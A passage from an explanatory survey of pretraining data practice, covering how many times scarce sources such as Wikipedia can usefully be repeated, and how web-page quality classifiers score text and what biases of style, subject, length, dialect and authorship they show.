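A developer who wants more encyclopedia text in a long training run soon has to repeat it. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied the limits of such repetition in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*. They carried out more than 2,000 training runs at Apple, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. Most runs mixed one scarce, repeated source with web text that was always new. The scarce sources included German text, mathematical pages and high-scoring web pages, and some later runs used Wikipedia and scientific papers together.

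An older rule of thumb is that repeated text starts to lose its value after about four epochs. That rule comes from experiments in which all of the training text repeats. Sedova and colleagues found that the best number of epochs could reach 15 to 20 when the repeated text was mixed with a steady supply of new web text. The new text keeps the model from fitting the repeated text too closely. Larger models overfitted sooner but reached a lower loss before that happened.

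The researchers describe the falling value of repeats with a formula. If a source has D tokens and the model goes through it r times, the source is worth

D × [1 + R(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/R))]

tokens of new text from the same source. R is a constant fitted to the experiments. If R were 10, four epochs would be worth about 3.6 epochs of new text, and twenty would be worth about 9.5. No amount of repetition could be worth more than 11. The new web text counts in full, and this is why a mixture can keep improving after the scarce source has little left to give. The predicted loss also includes a penalty that grows with the scarce source's weight.

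The researchers trained a small model on web text, Wikipedia and scientific papers. Using settings from the German experiments, they predicted that the best number of epochs would be 35 for Wikipedia and 17 for the papers. The mixture with those epoch counts gave a lower average loss on the two sources than the best mixture they had found by weighting each source in proportion to its size.

The figure of 35 epochs comes from experiments on Wikipedia samples of 10 million to 500 million tokens, so it shouldn't be taken as advice for the whole of Wikipedia. The best number of epochs fell quickly as the samples grew, from about 30 with the smallest samples to under 7 with samples 25 times as large. The best number rises again with longer training. Even twenty epochs of the encyclopedic text available for *Olmo 3* would make up about 1.25% of its main pretraining stage.

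Sedova and colleagues also tested whether to repeat the very best text or accept slightly worse text and repeat it less. They ranked web pages by quality score, treated the top of the ranking as the scarce source, and measured loss on the text used to train the quality classifier. The top 1% held 26 million tokens. In a short run, the top 5% worked best. After about 5 billion tokens of training, a selection that extended to the top 10% overtook it. By 30 billion tokens, this broader selection had a loss of 2.33, against 2.80 for the top 1%. A developer planning a long run therefore has reason to include slightly lower-ranked text before repeating a small set of the best text many times.

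In the other experiments, the researchers measured loss on unseen text from the scarce source. A developer can use those results to decide how often to repeat Wikipedia to get a model that predicts Wikipedia well, but a different number of repetitions may give the best model overall.

### Facts that need a minimum share

Small tests may also miss a benefit that appears only above a certain weight. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that the amount a model learns from a source of facts can jump once the source's share of the mixture passes a threshold. A similar jump occurs as models get larger. The frequency a fact needs before a model starts to learn it follows a power law in model size, and the supporting experiments include facts from Wikipedia.

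Methods that choose weights with tiny models may undervalue reference works. RegMix, for example, depends on the assumption that a mixture which ranks highly for a model with 1 million parameters also ranks highly for a much larger one. Liu and colleagues confirmed this for loss on web text, with models of up to 1 billion parameters. But the share of encyclopedia text a model needs before it learns facts from it may depend on the model's size. If so, a tiny model could make a small share look useless when a larger model would have learned from it.

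The threshold probably matters most for obscure facts. Thousands of pages may give the year of a national ban on lead paint, so that fact can appear often enough in training whatever weight Wikipedia has. The year in which one town banned it may appear only in the encyclopedia article and the painter's thread, so the article's weight could determine whether the model learns it at all. Saving reference works for midtraining is one way to give them a larger share of the training data for a while without using more text.

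### Scores and disputed facts

Most of the benchmarks in these experiments test whether a model can continue a passage sensibly, guess a missing word or answer a school science question. Few test factual recall, and on MMLU the small models scored close to chance. The clearest result on recall is the ten-point gain on TriviaQA in the DoReMi experiment, which lowered Wikipedia's weight.

Even a good recall test would not measure whether a model gives the better source's answer when two sources disagree, which matters for trust. TriviaQA marks an answer by comparing it with a list of accepted ones. It doesn't record whether the training data also contained a wrong answer, or where that answer came from. A proper test would need pairs of sources that contradict each other, a reliable record of which one is right, and several models trained with different weights for each source. None of the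 mixing experiments had this design, so a higher average score is poor evidence that extra weight makes a model more reliable on disputed points.

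## How quality classifiers score a document

A quality classifier scores single pages, whereas the mixing experiments set weights for whole sources or topics. The classifier usually estimates how likely a page is to come from the developers' examples of good text rather than from the ordinary web.

### The steps

Nait Saada and colleagues at Apple describe the usual procedure:

1. Choose a high-quality set, the documents that will serve as good examples. It can be small. The sets in their study ranged from about 2,000 documents to 6.3 million.
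2. Turn every document into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its text. They used sBert, a small language model that turns a document into 384 numbers. Many developers use fastText, a faster program that works from single words and short word sequences.
3. Take equal numbers of documents from the high-quality set and the crawl, and train a two-way classifier to tell them apart. Theirs was a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.
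4. Score a sample of the crawl to estimate the distribution of scores, and set the cutoff so that the chosen fraction of pages lies above it.
5. Score the rest of the crawl and keep the pages above the cutoff.

The negative examples are a random sample of crawled web pages. Nobody has judged them to be bad, and some are probably excellent. The classifier learns whatever separates them from the positive examples, which can include differences unrelated to quality, such as document length.

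### What the score measures

An ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of documents from each side, would give document x the score

s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

Here p_HQ(x) is the probability of drawing document x from the high-quality set, and p_LQ(x) is the probability of drawing it from the crawl, which researchers call the low-quality set. The score equals r / (r + 1), where r is the likelihood ratio p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x). The ranking of pages therefore depends only on r, which measures how much more common a document is in the high-quality set than in the crawl.

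Suppose the high-quality set is a collection of clear explanations, and the crawl contains three kinds of page about old paint. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of page | Per 100,000 documents in the high-quality set | Per 100,000 pages on the web | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction to lead paint | 40 | 20 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Explanation of how test kits detect lead | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.91 |
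| Advertisement for paint removal | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

General introductions are four times as common in the high-quality set as pages about test kits, so they are more typical of what the developers wanted. They still score lower because they are also very common on the web. With a cutoff of 0.8, the filter keeps the pages about test kits and discards every introduction.

A looser cutoff doesn't reproduce the high-quality set either. At 0.5, the filter keeps both kinds of explanation in the same proportions as on the web, with twenty introductions for every page about test kits. The high-quality set has four introductions for every such page. No cutoff gives the right mix, because the filter can only keep or drop pages and can't change their relative frequency.

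### Examples of good text, from Wikipedia to school lessons

*CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) introduced an influential early filter that used no negative examples. It trained a simple language model on Wikipedia in each of 48 languages. Each model predicts each piece of a word from the four pieces before it. *CCNet* then measured every web page's perplexity, which is low when the model predicts the text well. This score depends only on how closely a page resembles Wikipedia, so a general introduction to lead paint isn't penalised for being common.

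The researchers sorted the pages in each language by score into three equal parts. News articles and other well-written text tended to land in the best third. Blog comments that read like speech and specialised forums full of jargon could land in the worst third even when there was nothing wrong with them, and the retired painter's thread might well have landed there too. The researchers therefore decided not to discard anything based on the score.

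They also trained BERT, an early language model, on either Wikipedia or the best third of the web text. With roughly similar amounts of text, the English model trained on web text scored 85.0 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and the one trained on Wikipedia scored 82.8. This was an early sign, in 2019, that pages picked for resembling Wikipedia could be better training material than Wikipedia.

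For GPT-3, OpenAI used a two-way classifier. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the positive examples came from WebText (an earlier version of WebText2), Wikipedia and a collection of books, and the negative examples from unfiltered Common Crawl. Instead of a fixed cutoff, OpenAI compared 1 − s with a random number drawn from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small numbers and a few large ones. It kept the page if the random number was larger. The probability of keeping a page works out as

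(2 − s)^(−α)

with α set to 9. A page with a score of 1 always stays, one with 0.9 has a 42% chance, and one with 0.5 has a chance of 2.6%. Even a page with a score of 0 survives about once in 500 times. The researchers wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some that looked unlike their examples.

Gao and colleagues used the same rule for The Pile with α = 3, which gives a page with a score of 0.5 a 30% chance of being kept. They chose that value to get the amount of text they needed, and it kept 24% of their Common Crawl sample. At α = 9, the rule would have kept 6%. Their positive examples came from OpenWebText2, an open collection modelled on WebText.

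*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) tests six values of α with a classifier of this kind. Every training set was 40 gigabytes, so stricter filters needed more raw crawl to produce that much text. Filtering too strictly could make the model worse. The suggested reason was Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people select heavily on it.

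After running the CCNet steps, Touvron and colleagues at Meta trained a linear classifier to separate pages that Wikipedia cites as references from random pages, and discarded every page it did not label as a reference. Wikipedia's editors had chosen those references to support particular claims, but the team used those choices to filter millions of pages that no editor had seen. A government page about lead paint would probably pass, but the painter's thread probably wouldn't, since editors rarely cite forums.

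*DataComp-LM* has the clearest comparison of high-quality sets. It trained fastText classifiers on about 400,000 documents each, half positive and half negative, and changed only the positive examples. One positive set combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written largely by language models, with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The paper then used each classifier to select the top 10% of pages and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection.

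| Positive examples | Average of 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Mix resembling GPT-3's | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |

Choosing pages that resemble Wikipedia worked much worse than choosing pages that resemble answers to questions. It may even have been worse than using no classifier, since a model of the same size trained on RefinedWeb, a corpus cleaned with rules and deduplication, scored 36.9. That comparison is rough because the classifiers filtered the project's own reproduction of RefinedWeb, not the original. The poor result for OpenWebText2 may help explain why strict filtering did harm in the 2021 test, which used the same positive examples.

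*DataComp-LM* compared filters using smaller models. Keeping only the top 20% of pages by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the links to a page, produced a model that scored 26.1 on benchmarks, against 27.5 without that filter. The score was 29.0 with a perplexity filter similar to the one in CCNet, and 30.2 with the fastText classifier. Filtering pages by their text therefore led to better benchmark scores than filtering by their links.

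### Grades instead of examples

The FineWeb-Edu corpus was built with a grading instruction instead of a high-quality set. Llama 3, a large language model, graded about 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The developers then trained a much smaller model to copy the grades. Its score is not a likelihood ratio, because the pages it was trained on have grades instead of a good or ordinary label.

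The grades come from a judgement about content, but wording still affects them. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) showed this in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* by reformatting pages in Wikipedia's style. The small model is also a fairly rough copy. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025) give its macro F1 as 0.50, where a perfect copy would score 1. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and macro F1 averages this over the six grades.

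AlOtaibi and colleagues repeated the procedure for Arabic. A large model graded 100,000 pages, and a small model trained to reproduce its grades reached an F1 of 0.48. An Arabic translation of the instruction produced lower grades than the English original on the same 10,000 pages. Keeping only pages graded 2 or higher raised the average score of a 1.2-billion-parameter model from 34.0 to 34.7. Three runs on the final corpus had a standard deviation of 0.35, so the gain is small but probably real.

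They also tested fastText classifiers on 52 pages that people had labelled, half of them good. A classifier whose only positive examples came from Arabic Wikipedia was right 54% of the time, little better than guessing, because it rejected nearly all the good pages. Another, whose positive examples also included pages from an already filtered web corpus, was right 90% of the time. The test was tiny and the two classifiers also had different negative examples, but the first one's failure suggests that good web pages can look very different from encyclopedia articles.

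### A classifier that had never seen French

Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, tested whether a classifier can score pages in a language missing from its training examples. This would help with languages that have little good text to use as examples. They used vectors from XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on about 100 languages that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The positive examples were mainly exam questions and instructions with answers.

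In one experiment, a classifier trained on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic scored French web pages, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with that of a classifier trained on French. The researchers then trained 1-billion-parameter models on the top-scoring pages from each. The model that used the Nordic classifier averaged 41.5%, the one that used the French classifier 40.9%, and one without any quality classifier 39.5%.

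The Nordic classifier's lead over the French one is too small to mean much, since a different sample of training examples could shift French results by about 0.8 points. But the Nordic classifier clearly transferred to French, and Turki and colleagues could not determine why. The vectors may capture something about clear and informative writing in any language, or the classifier may have learned formatting that the positive examples share across languages, such as instruction templates.

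They also changed the negative examples, which determine one of the two terms in the likelihood ratio. Random web pages include a lot of menus and spam, which are easy to tell from good text. So they scored the French web with a first classifier and used pages between the 50th and 75th percentiles as negative examples for a second one. These pages were fluent but not very informative. The average score rose from 40.9% to 41.7%, but this gain is about as large as the variation between samples.

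### Higher scores, less resemblance

Developers often say that they would train on the high-quality set itself if it were large enough, and that the classifier finds the closest substitute. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this in a study they revised in June 2026. Their crawl was RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens. They used five high-quality sets:

- OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with machine-written answers
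- the instructions and Reddit explanations from *DataComp-LM*
- KnowledgePile, a collection of knowledge-rich web text
- OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages
- ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions

For each set, they trained 350-million-parameter models on selections of different strictness, using about 8 billion tokens per model. Every selection had enough text to avoid repeating any, so the effects came from the selection alone. They then measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy and its loss on the high-quality set.

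Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter, except with OpenWebMath, where it dropped at the strictest settings, probably because the selected text was too specialised. If the filter worked by finding text like the high-quality set, the loss on that set should have kept falling as the filter became stricter. It did so only for ARC-Easy. For the other four sets, the loss fell and then rose. Models trained on text selected by strict filters that used OpenOrca or KnowledgePile predicted the high-quality set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

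The link between loss and resemblance comes from a standard formula. If a model captured the distribution of its training text perfectly, its loss on the high-quality set would be

H(HQ) + KL(HQ ‖ filtered)

The first term is the entropy of the high-quality set, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, and filtering the crawl doesn't change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the filtered text represents the high-quality set. A rising loss therefore means that the filtered text is becoming less like the high-quality set. This is only an approximation, because small models don't capture their training text perfectly.

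### Removing noise

Nait Saada and colleagues explain the result with the likelihood ratio. A strict filter favours text that is rare on the ordinary web, so it passes over the parts of the high-quality set that look like ordinary web text, such as the general introductions in the paint example. In effect, the filter selects from the high-quality set as well as from the crawl. Because the crawl is so noisy, the high-quality documents that resemble it are likely to be the worse ones, and losing text like them does little harm.

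To check this, they scored the documents in KnowledgePile with its own classifier and divided them into ten equal groups. As the filter became stricter, the models' loss kept falling on the highest-scoring group but rose sharply on the lowest-scoring one. The average loss across all ten groups fell and then rose, as they had seen before. They also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model further on KnowledgePile. Training on the top-scoring tenth improved the model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, but training on the same amount of text from the whole set did not.

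A second check used importance sampling, which tries to select crawl pages whose overall distribution matches that of the high-quality set. With OpenOrca as the target, importance sampling gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did, as intended, but also lower benchmark accuracy. With ARC-Easy as the target, it beat the classifier on both measures. Closely matching the high-quality set therefore helps when that set is the test itself, but may not when it is a general collection of good text.

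They then asked whether filtered text could beat a high-quality set that was large enough to train on. No hand-picked set was, so they built one:

1. They trained a classifier with OpenOrca as the high-quality set and took the top 20% of the crawl.
2. They treated this selection as a new high-quality set and trained a second classifier on it.
3. They trained one model on the new high-quality set and another on the top 1% of pages according to the second classifier.

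The first model reached 50.1% accuracy and the second 53.8%. This is good evidence that more text from a high-quality set isn't always the best addition. But the set in this test was itself filtered web text, so the result doesn't show that filtered pages are better than an encyclopedia or textbooks. The older BERT result for Wikipedia addresses that comparison more directly, although it comes from a much smaller model and a single benchmark.

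Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the score works as a general scale of quality. They define text A as cleaner than text B if a model trained on A predicts B better than a model trained on B does. This can happen because clean text is easier to learn from. When they damaged text by shuffling the tokens in some documents, the less damaged versions mostly counted as cleaner than the more damaged ones. Classifier scores did not produce such an order. Models trained on pages with middling scores predicted both the bottom 30% and the top 5% of pages better than models trained on those groups did.

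*Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, repeats the explanation that filtered data resemble a filtered part of the high-quality set. But removing noise may be only part of why filtering helps. Accuracy often kept rising with very strict filters, when most of the obvious junk was probably gone. The selected pages also moved closer to the benchmarks in subject and wording. Using ARC-Easy itself as the high-quality set gave the best results on ARC-Easy, and no set was best for every benchmark. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the method is best seen as "a way to better align with downstream evaluations". A loose filter probably helps mainly by removing junk, and a very strict one by selecting text that resembles the tests.

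### Whether large models need the filter

If filters help by removing noise, they should help less when a model can cope with noise. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found this pattern in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which followed the DataComp-LM recipe and kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of many sizes on each version, repeating the text as many times as was useful, and measured loss on three collections of cleaner text.

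The smallest model did better with most of the filters, however long it trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions. Even adding documents with their words in random order could lower the loss of a large enough model. Mohri and colleagues suggest that such a model can keep junk apart from useful text and still learn from the junk, for example that "France" and "Paris" often occur together.

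Even so, developers probably can't drop their filters soon. The researchers estimate that, on the full 240 trillion tokens of the DataComp-LM pool, unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb-style filtering at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far. They extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, so the estimate could be far off.

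The researchers expect false statements to harm a model more than junk text does. A model can learn to treat random words as a separate kind of text, but a page that gives the wrong capital of France looks just like a page that gives the right one. To see how common pages with false statements are, they searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model classify them. On average, between 2 and 6 documents per question supported the correct answer, and at most 0.23 contradicted it. They chose subjects with rare keywords, such as world religions and medical genetics, so the ratio could be quite different for topics where people have a reason to publish false claims.

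## What quality classifiers reward: style, subject and writer

A quality classifier scores a page from its text alone, so the score can depend on anything the text reflects, including style, length, subject and the writer's background. Researchers have measured all of these effects, and some are large. In the main test, scores had almost no link to factual reliability.

### The same pages in Wikipedia's style

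Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz changed the style of web pages while trying to preserve their information. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb, the web corpus that FineWeb-Edu was selected from, and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article. They told it to keep every fact, date and name, add nothing, and stay within about 10% of the original length. Then they scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two classifiers that NVIDIA built for its Nemotron-CC corpus. All three classifiers start from the same small language model, so they are more like variations on one design than independent tests.

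| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that newly passed at a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but the main text gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu and just over 7% for NemoCurator Mixtral. The main text is probably right, since it discusses each of the three classifiers separately.

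A rise of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 5, with 6% of rewritten pages newly passing, could be substantial because few pages pass in the first place. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), FineWeb-Edu holds 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. Another 6% would increase the intake by roughly two-thirds. The comparison is loose because one figure counts tokens and the other pages, and because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz don't say how many pages dropped below the threshold after rewriting. At a stricter threshold of 4, about 1% of the rewritten pages newly passed the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

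The effect varied a lot from page to page. A chatty first-person review of a chocolate tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76 once it had a heading and described what "a user" had done. An invitation to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. A lesson on binary code, which already scored 4.17, fell slightly to 4.15. The retired painter's forum thread is much more like the tea review than the lesson, so the same changes would probably raise its score.

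To see whether this depended on subject, the researchers sorted FineWeb pages into 26 subjects and took 20,000 from each. Rewriting raised the average FineWeb-Edu score in every subject. In books and literature, the 25th-percentile score of the rewritten pages was almost as high as the median score of the originals.

Some of the problem comes from the language model whose grades the classifier is trained to predict. Three master's students graded each of 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu instruction, and their grades averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers chose these pages from the ones whose scores had changed most after rewriting, sampling evenly across the language model's grades. High grades are rare on the web, so an even sample overrepresents them, and some will be high by chance, so that any other grader would score those pages lower. The gap on ordinary pages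 could be considerably smaller.

The instruction itself also rewards style. The fourth point is partly for "a clear and consistent writing style", and disorganised, incoherent pages are described as typical of a low grade. So the developers asked for a modest rise when a page is tidied. A rise of more than two points for a tea review is harder to defend, because tidying doesn't make the review more useful in a primary school.

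The experiment has other weaknesses. The rewriter was instructed not to add content, but its version of the binary lesson ends with a new sentence recommending the resource to educators. It may also have cleaned up clutter that deserved a low score. The experiment didn't test a rewrite in another tidy style, such as a news report, so it can't show whether Wikipedia's style or orderly prose in general raised the scores. Nobody trained a model on the pages that newly passed, so it's also unclear whether admitting them does any harm.

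### Length and subject

Page length can affect scores too. Nait Saada and colleagues found that their classifier gave shorter pages higher scores when the high-quality set was OpenOrca, whose documents are shorter than typical web pages. Restricting the lengths of the OpenOrca examples didn't remove this bias until the researchers also chose shorter web pages as negative examples. A classifier trained on KnowledgePile didn't have the bias.

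GPT-3's filter seems to have done the opposite. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and used it to score articles from American high school newspapers. They ran a regression on 10,000 opinion pieces to estimate the effect of each feature with the others held fixed. Doubling the length raised the score by about 9 percentage points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by about 5.

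Subject mattered more than either. Pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher. The researchers found the same pattern in 12,100 essays from an English exam. Quality scores depended heavily on the exam question but had a correlation of only 0.12 with the grades human examiners gave. Essays about whether advertisements oversell products scored far higher than essays about travelling in groups, which tend to draw on personal experience.

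Newer classifiers also strongly favour certain subjects, and one study measured how much of their benefit comes from this preference. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials, academic writing and comment sections, then looked at what FineWeb-Edu and the fastText classifier from *DataComp-LM* selected. Both favoured science, health, history and politics, along with tutorials, question-and-answer forums and explanatory articles. The *DataComp-LM* classifier kept many more pages about entertainment and games than FineWeb-Edu did, and more comment sections, so the painter's thread would probably have a better chance with it.

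Next, they copied each classifier's proportions of topics and formats but chose pages at random within those categories. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores on nine benchmarks.

| Classifier | No classifier | Classifier's proportions, random pages | Full classifier | Share of the gain from proportions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 51.6 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 84% |
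| *DataComp-LM* fastText | 51.6 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 35% |

Most of FineWeb-Edu's benchmark gains therefore come from selecting certain kinds of page, and little comes from separating better pages from worse ones of the same kind. The *DataComp-LM* classifier does more to separate good pages from bad within a kind. The percentages are rough because they come from single runs of small models, but the difference between the two classifiers is large.

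A classifier's subject preferences can also lower test scores. Filtering with the FineWeb-Edu classifier lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 57.5 to 56.0. When the researchers kept the classifier but adjusted the mix of topics and formats to suit the tests, the HellaSwag score rose to 62.5 and the average across tests rose to 56.2.

The two classifiers also disagree about which websites are good. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) listed the 1,000 most common web domains among the pages each classifier rated highly in one Common Crawl release. Only 368 domains were on both lists. In response, NVIDIA combined several classifiers so that a good page rejected by one could still be accepted by another.

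### Whose writing passes

A filter that favors certain subjects and styles can easily favor certain people too. Gururangan and colleagues studied school newspapers because they could link each school to census data. Across 968 schools, the rebuilt GPT-3 filter gave higher average scores to newspapers from larger schools and from places that were wealthier, more urban and better educated. Each effect was modest. Scores were about 1 percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, and likewise where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher. All the factors together explained only about 14% of the variation between schools. But these factors often occur together, so a newspaper from a poor rural district can score well below one from a rich suburb.

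*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied adults on a much larger scale. The researchers collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used that page to work out who ran the site and where, and put another page from the same site through ten filters. These included copies of the GPT-3 and LLaMA classifiers, rule-based filters and language detectors. To compare the classifiers, the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages or kept only the highest-scoring 10%. A classifier that scored all groups alike would remove or keep 10% of each group.

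The rebuilt GPT-3 filter removed 33% of pages by home inspectors, who may well know more about lead paint than most people writing online. It kept 38% of pages by news correspondents. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations scored slightly higher with all five classifiers and perplexity filters that the researchers tested. Topic generally mattered more than region, but the language detectors gave low scores to English pages from Asia even after the researchers accounted for topic.

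Nearly every filter favoured individuals over organisations, even among pages on the same topic, partly because company pages are shorter and more repetitive. The researchers had guessed that organisations would do better because they can afford editors.

Developers have since largely replaced the filters those two studies tested. *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to repeating the tests with a newer method. The researchers had a language model rate pages for educational value and three other qualities, then applied the ratings to the same 10.3 million websites and again selected 10%. Selecting for educational value kept 16% of pages about research and universities and 6% of pages about women's fashion. It kept pages by speech pathologists at a high rate and pages by bands and DJs at a low rate. The results were slightly more balanced than with the older filters,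 but only because the researchers sampled pages with some randomness. When they took only the top-rated pages, as a filter with a fixed cutoff does, the imbalances grew much larger. They also noticed that some pages got high educational ratings for being about schools, even though they didn't teach anything.

Dialect is another possible source of bias. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, studied African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. An automatic detector found it in about 0.03% of FineWeb documents but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu documents, roughly a thirtieth of the share. The researchers also ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages that the detector had confidently classified as either African American Language or White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American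 Language pages.

The direction of this result is plausible, but its size is hard to trust because the detector makes so many mistakes. When native speakers checked samples from another web corpus, they found features of the dialect in only 23% to 31% of the texts for which the detector was most confident. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names, which a good filter should remove. These lists might also explain why some filters didn't disfavour the dialect. Two of those three filters used Wikipedia as a model of good text, and Lucy and colleagues had found that a Wikipedia-based classifier favours pages about music.

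Toxicity filters have their own biases. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a blocklist of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two linguistics students read a sample of the flagged text and would have kept 88.5% of it. The share may be lower for flagged text in general, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed. A toxicity filter could therefore remove a well-written, educational page about transgender health, either before or after a quality classifier scores it.

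None of these audits tested how a language model trained on the filtered text treats the groups in question. The selection biases are fairly well established, at least for the older filters, but their effect on a finished model is mostly inferred.

### Why a filter that responds to style can still help

A developer could fairly reply that the filters work. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu matched the MMLU score of one trained on Matrix, another open corpus, with almost ten times fewer tokens. Sensitivity to style does little damage as long as style and substance usually go together. Few people write tea reviews in the style of an encyclopedia, so a classifier that would overrate such a review rarely has to score one. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz accept that such filters have produced better models, but they worry that someone who wants particular text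 in a corpus could deliberately reformat it to pass the filter, which is easy to do with a language model.

*QuRating* contains the best evidence on whether style itself is useful. For each quality, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to compare 250,000 pairs of texts, for example by asking which had the more "polished and beautiful" writing. They then trained a smaller model to give each text a rating, s, so that the difference between two ratings predicts which text GPT-3.5 would prefer. They scaled the ratings to a standard deviation of 1 and selected texts with probability proportional to e^(s/2), so a text one standard deviation above average was about 1.65 times as likely to be selected as an average one. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens chosen this way, and compared them with models trained on random text or on text selected to resemble Wikipedia.

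| Basis for choosing the text | Average of ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 42.9 |
| Random choice | 44.9 |
| Writing style | 45.0 |
| Required expertise | 46.0 |
| Facts and trivia | 46.2 |
| Educational value | 46.7 |

Selecting well-written text barely improved the model, and selecting text that resembles Wikipedia made it worse. Selecting for educational value helped about as much as training on 50% more random text. So if FineWeb-Edu improves models, the reason is probably the content it selects, with its preference for encyclopedic style as a mostly harmless side effect. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-3.5 counted literary prose as "polished and beautiful", and such prose is very different from the plain headings and neutral tone that raised scores in the rewriting experiment.

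### Whether high scores go with accuracy

Style could also be a useful sign of accuracy. People who write carefully may also be careful with facts, and publishers with editors often have fact-checkers. If so, a filter that rewards careful writing would also favour true claims, without anybody having to check them.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the rebuilt GPT-3 filter favors news from factually reliable outlets. They scored 9,900 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two sets of scores had almost the same distribution (p = 0.085). With samples this large, that p-value means the gap between the distributions was about 2 percentage points at its widest, so the filter would have passed nearly equal shares of reliable and unreliable articles at any cutoff.

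This is strong evidence about that filter and that kind of text, but it doesn't rule out a link elsewhere. Both groups of outlets publish articles with headlines, quotations and third-person prose, so the filter had little difference in style to detect. Across the whole web, which includes spam and garbled product listings, a high score may well go with fewer errors. The ratings also applied to outlets rather than individual articles, and an unreliable outlet can publish plenty of accurate articles. Still, when sources disagree about a fact that matters to people, both sides often write in a professional style, and the filter didn't help distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones in text of that kind.

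Later audits of newer classifiers measured subject, format, dialect and occupation, but none repeated the comparison of reliable and unreliable sources. The indirect evidence is mixed. In *Organize the Web*, choosing text with FineWeb-Edu raised the MMLU score from 30.3 to 34.3, which would be surprising if the selected pages were full of mistakes about academic subjects. But random pages in the classifier's preferred proportions of topics and formats produced 73% of that gain, so at most about a quarter of it could come from picking more accurate pages within each topic and format. *Organize the Web* mentions factual errors as something its categories can't capture but a score for individual pages might.

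The FineWeb-Edu instruction covers relevance to the school curriculum, coherence, clarity and suitable difficulty, but not accuracy, so there is little reason to expect its scores to reflect whether a page is accurate. Even the "facts and trivia" rating in *QuRating* depends on how many facts a text contains, and GPT-3.5 had no instruction to check them, so a page with many wrong dates could score very well.

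The rewriting experiment also suggests that quality classifiers reward style. Scores rose by 0.3 to 0.4 points even though the rewriter was instructed to preserve every claim, including the false ones.

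## Web text rewritten by laboratories in the style of reference works

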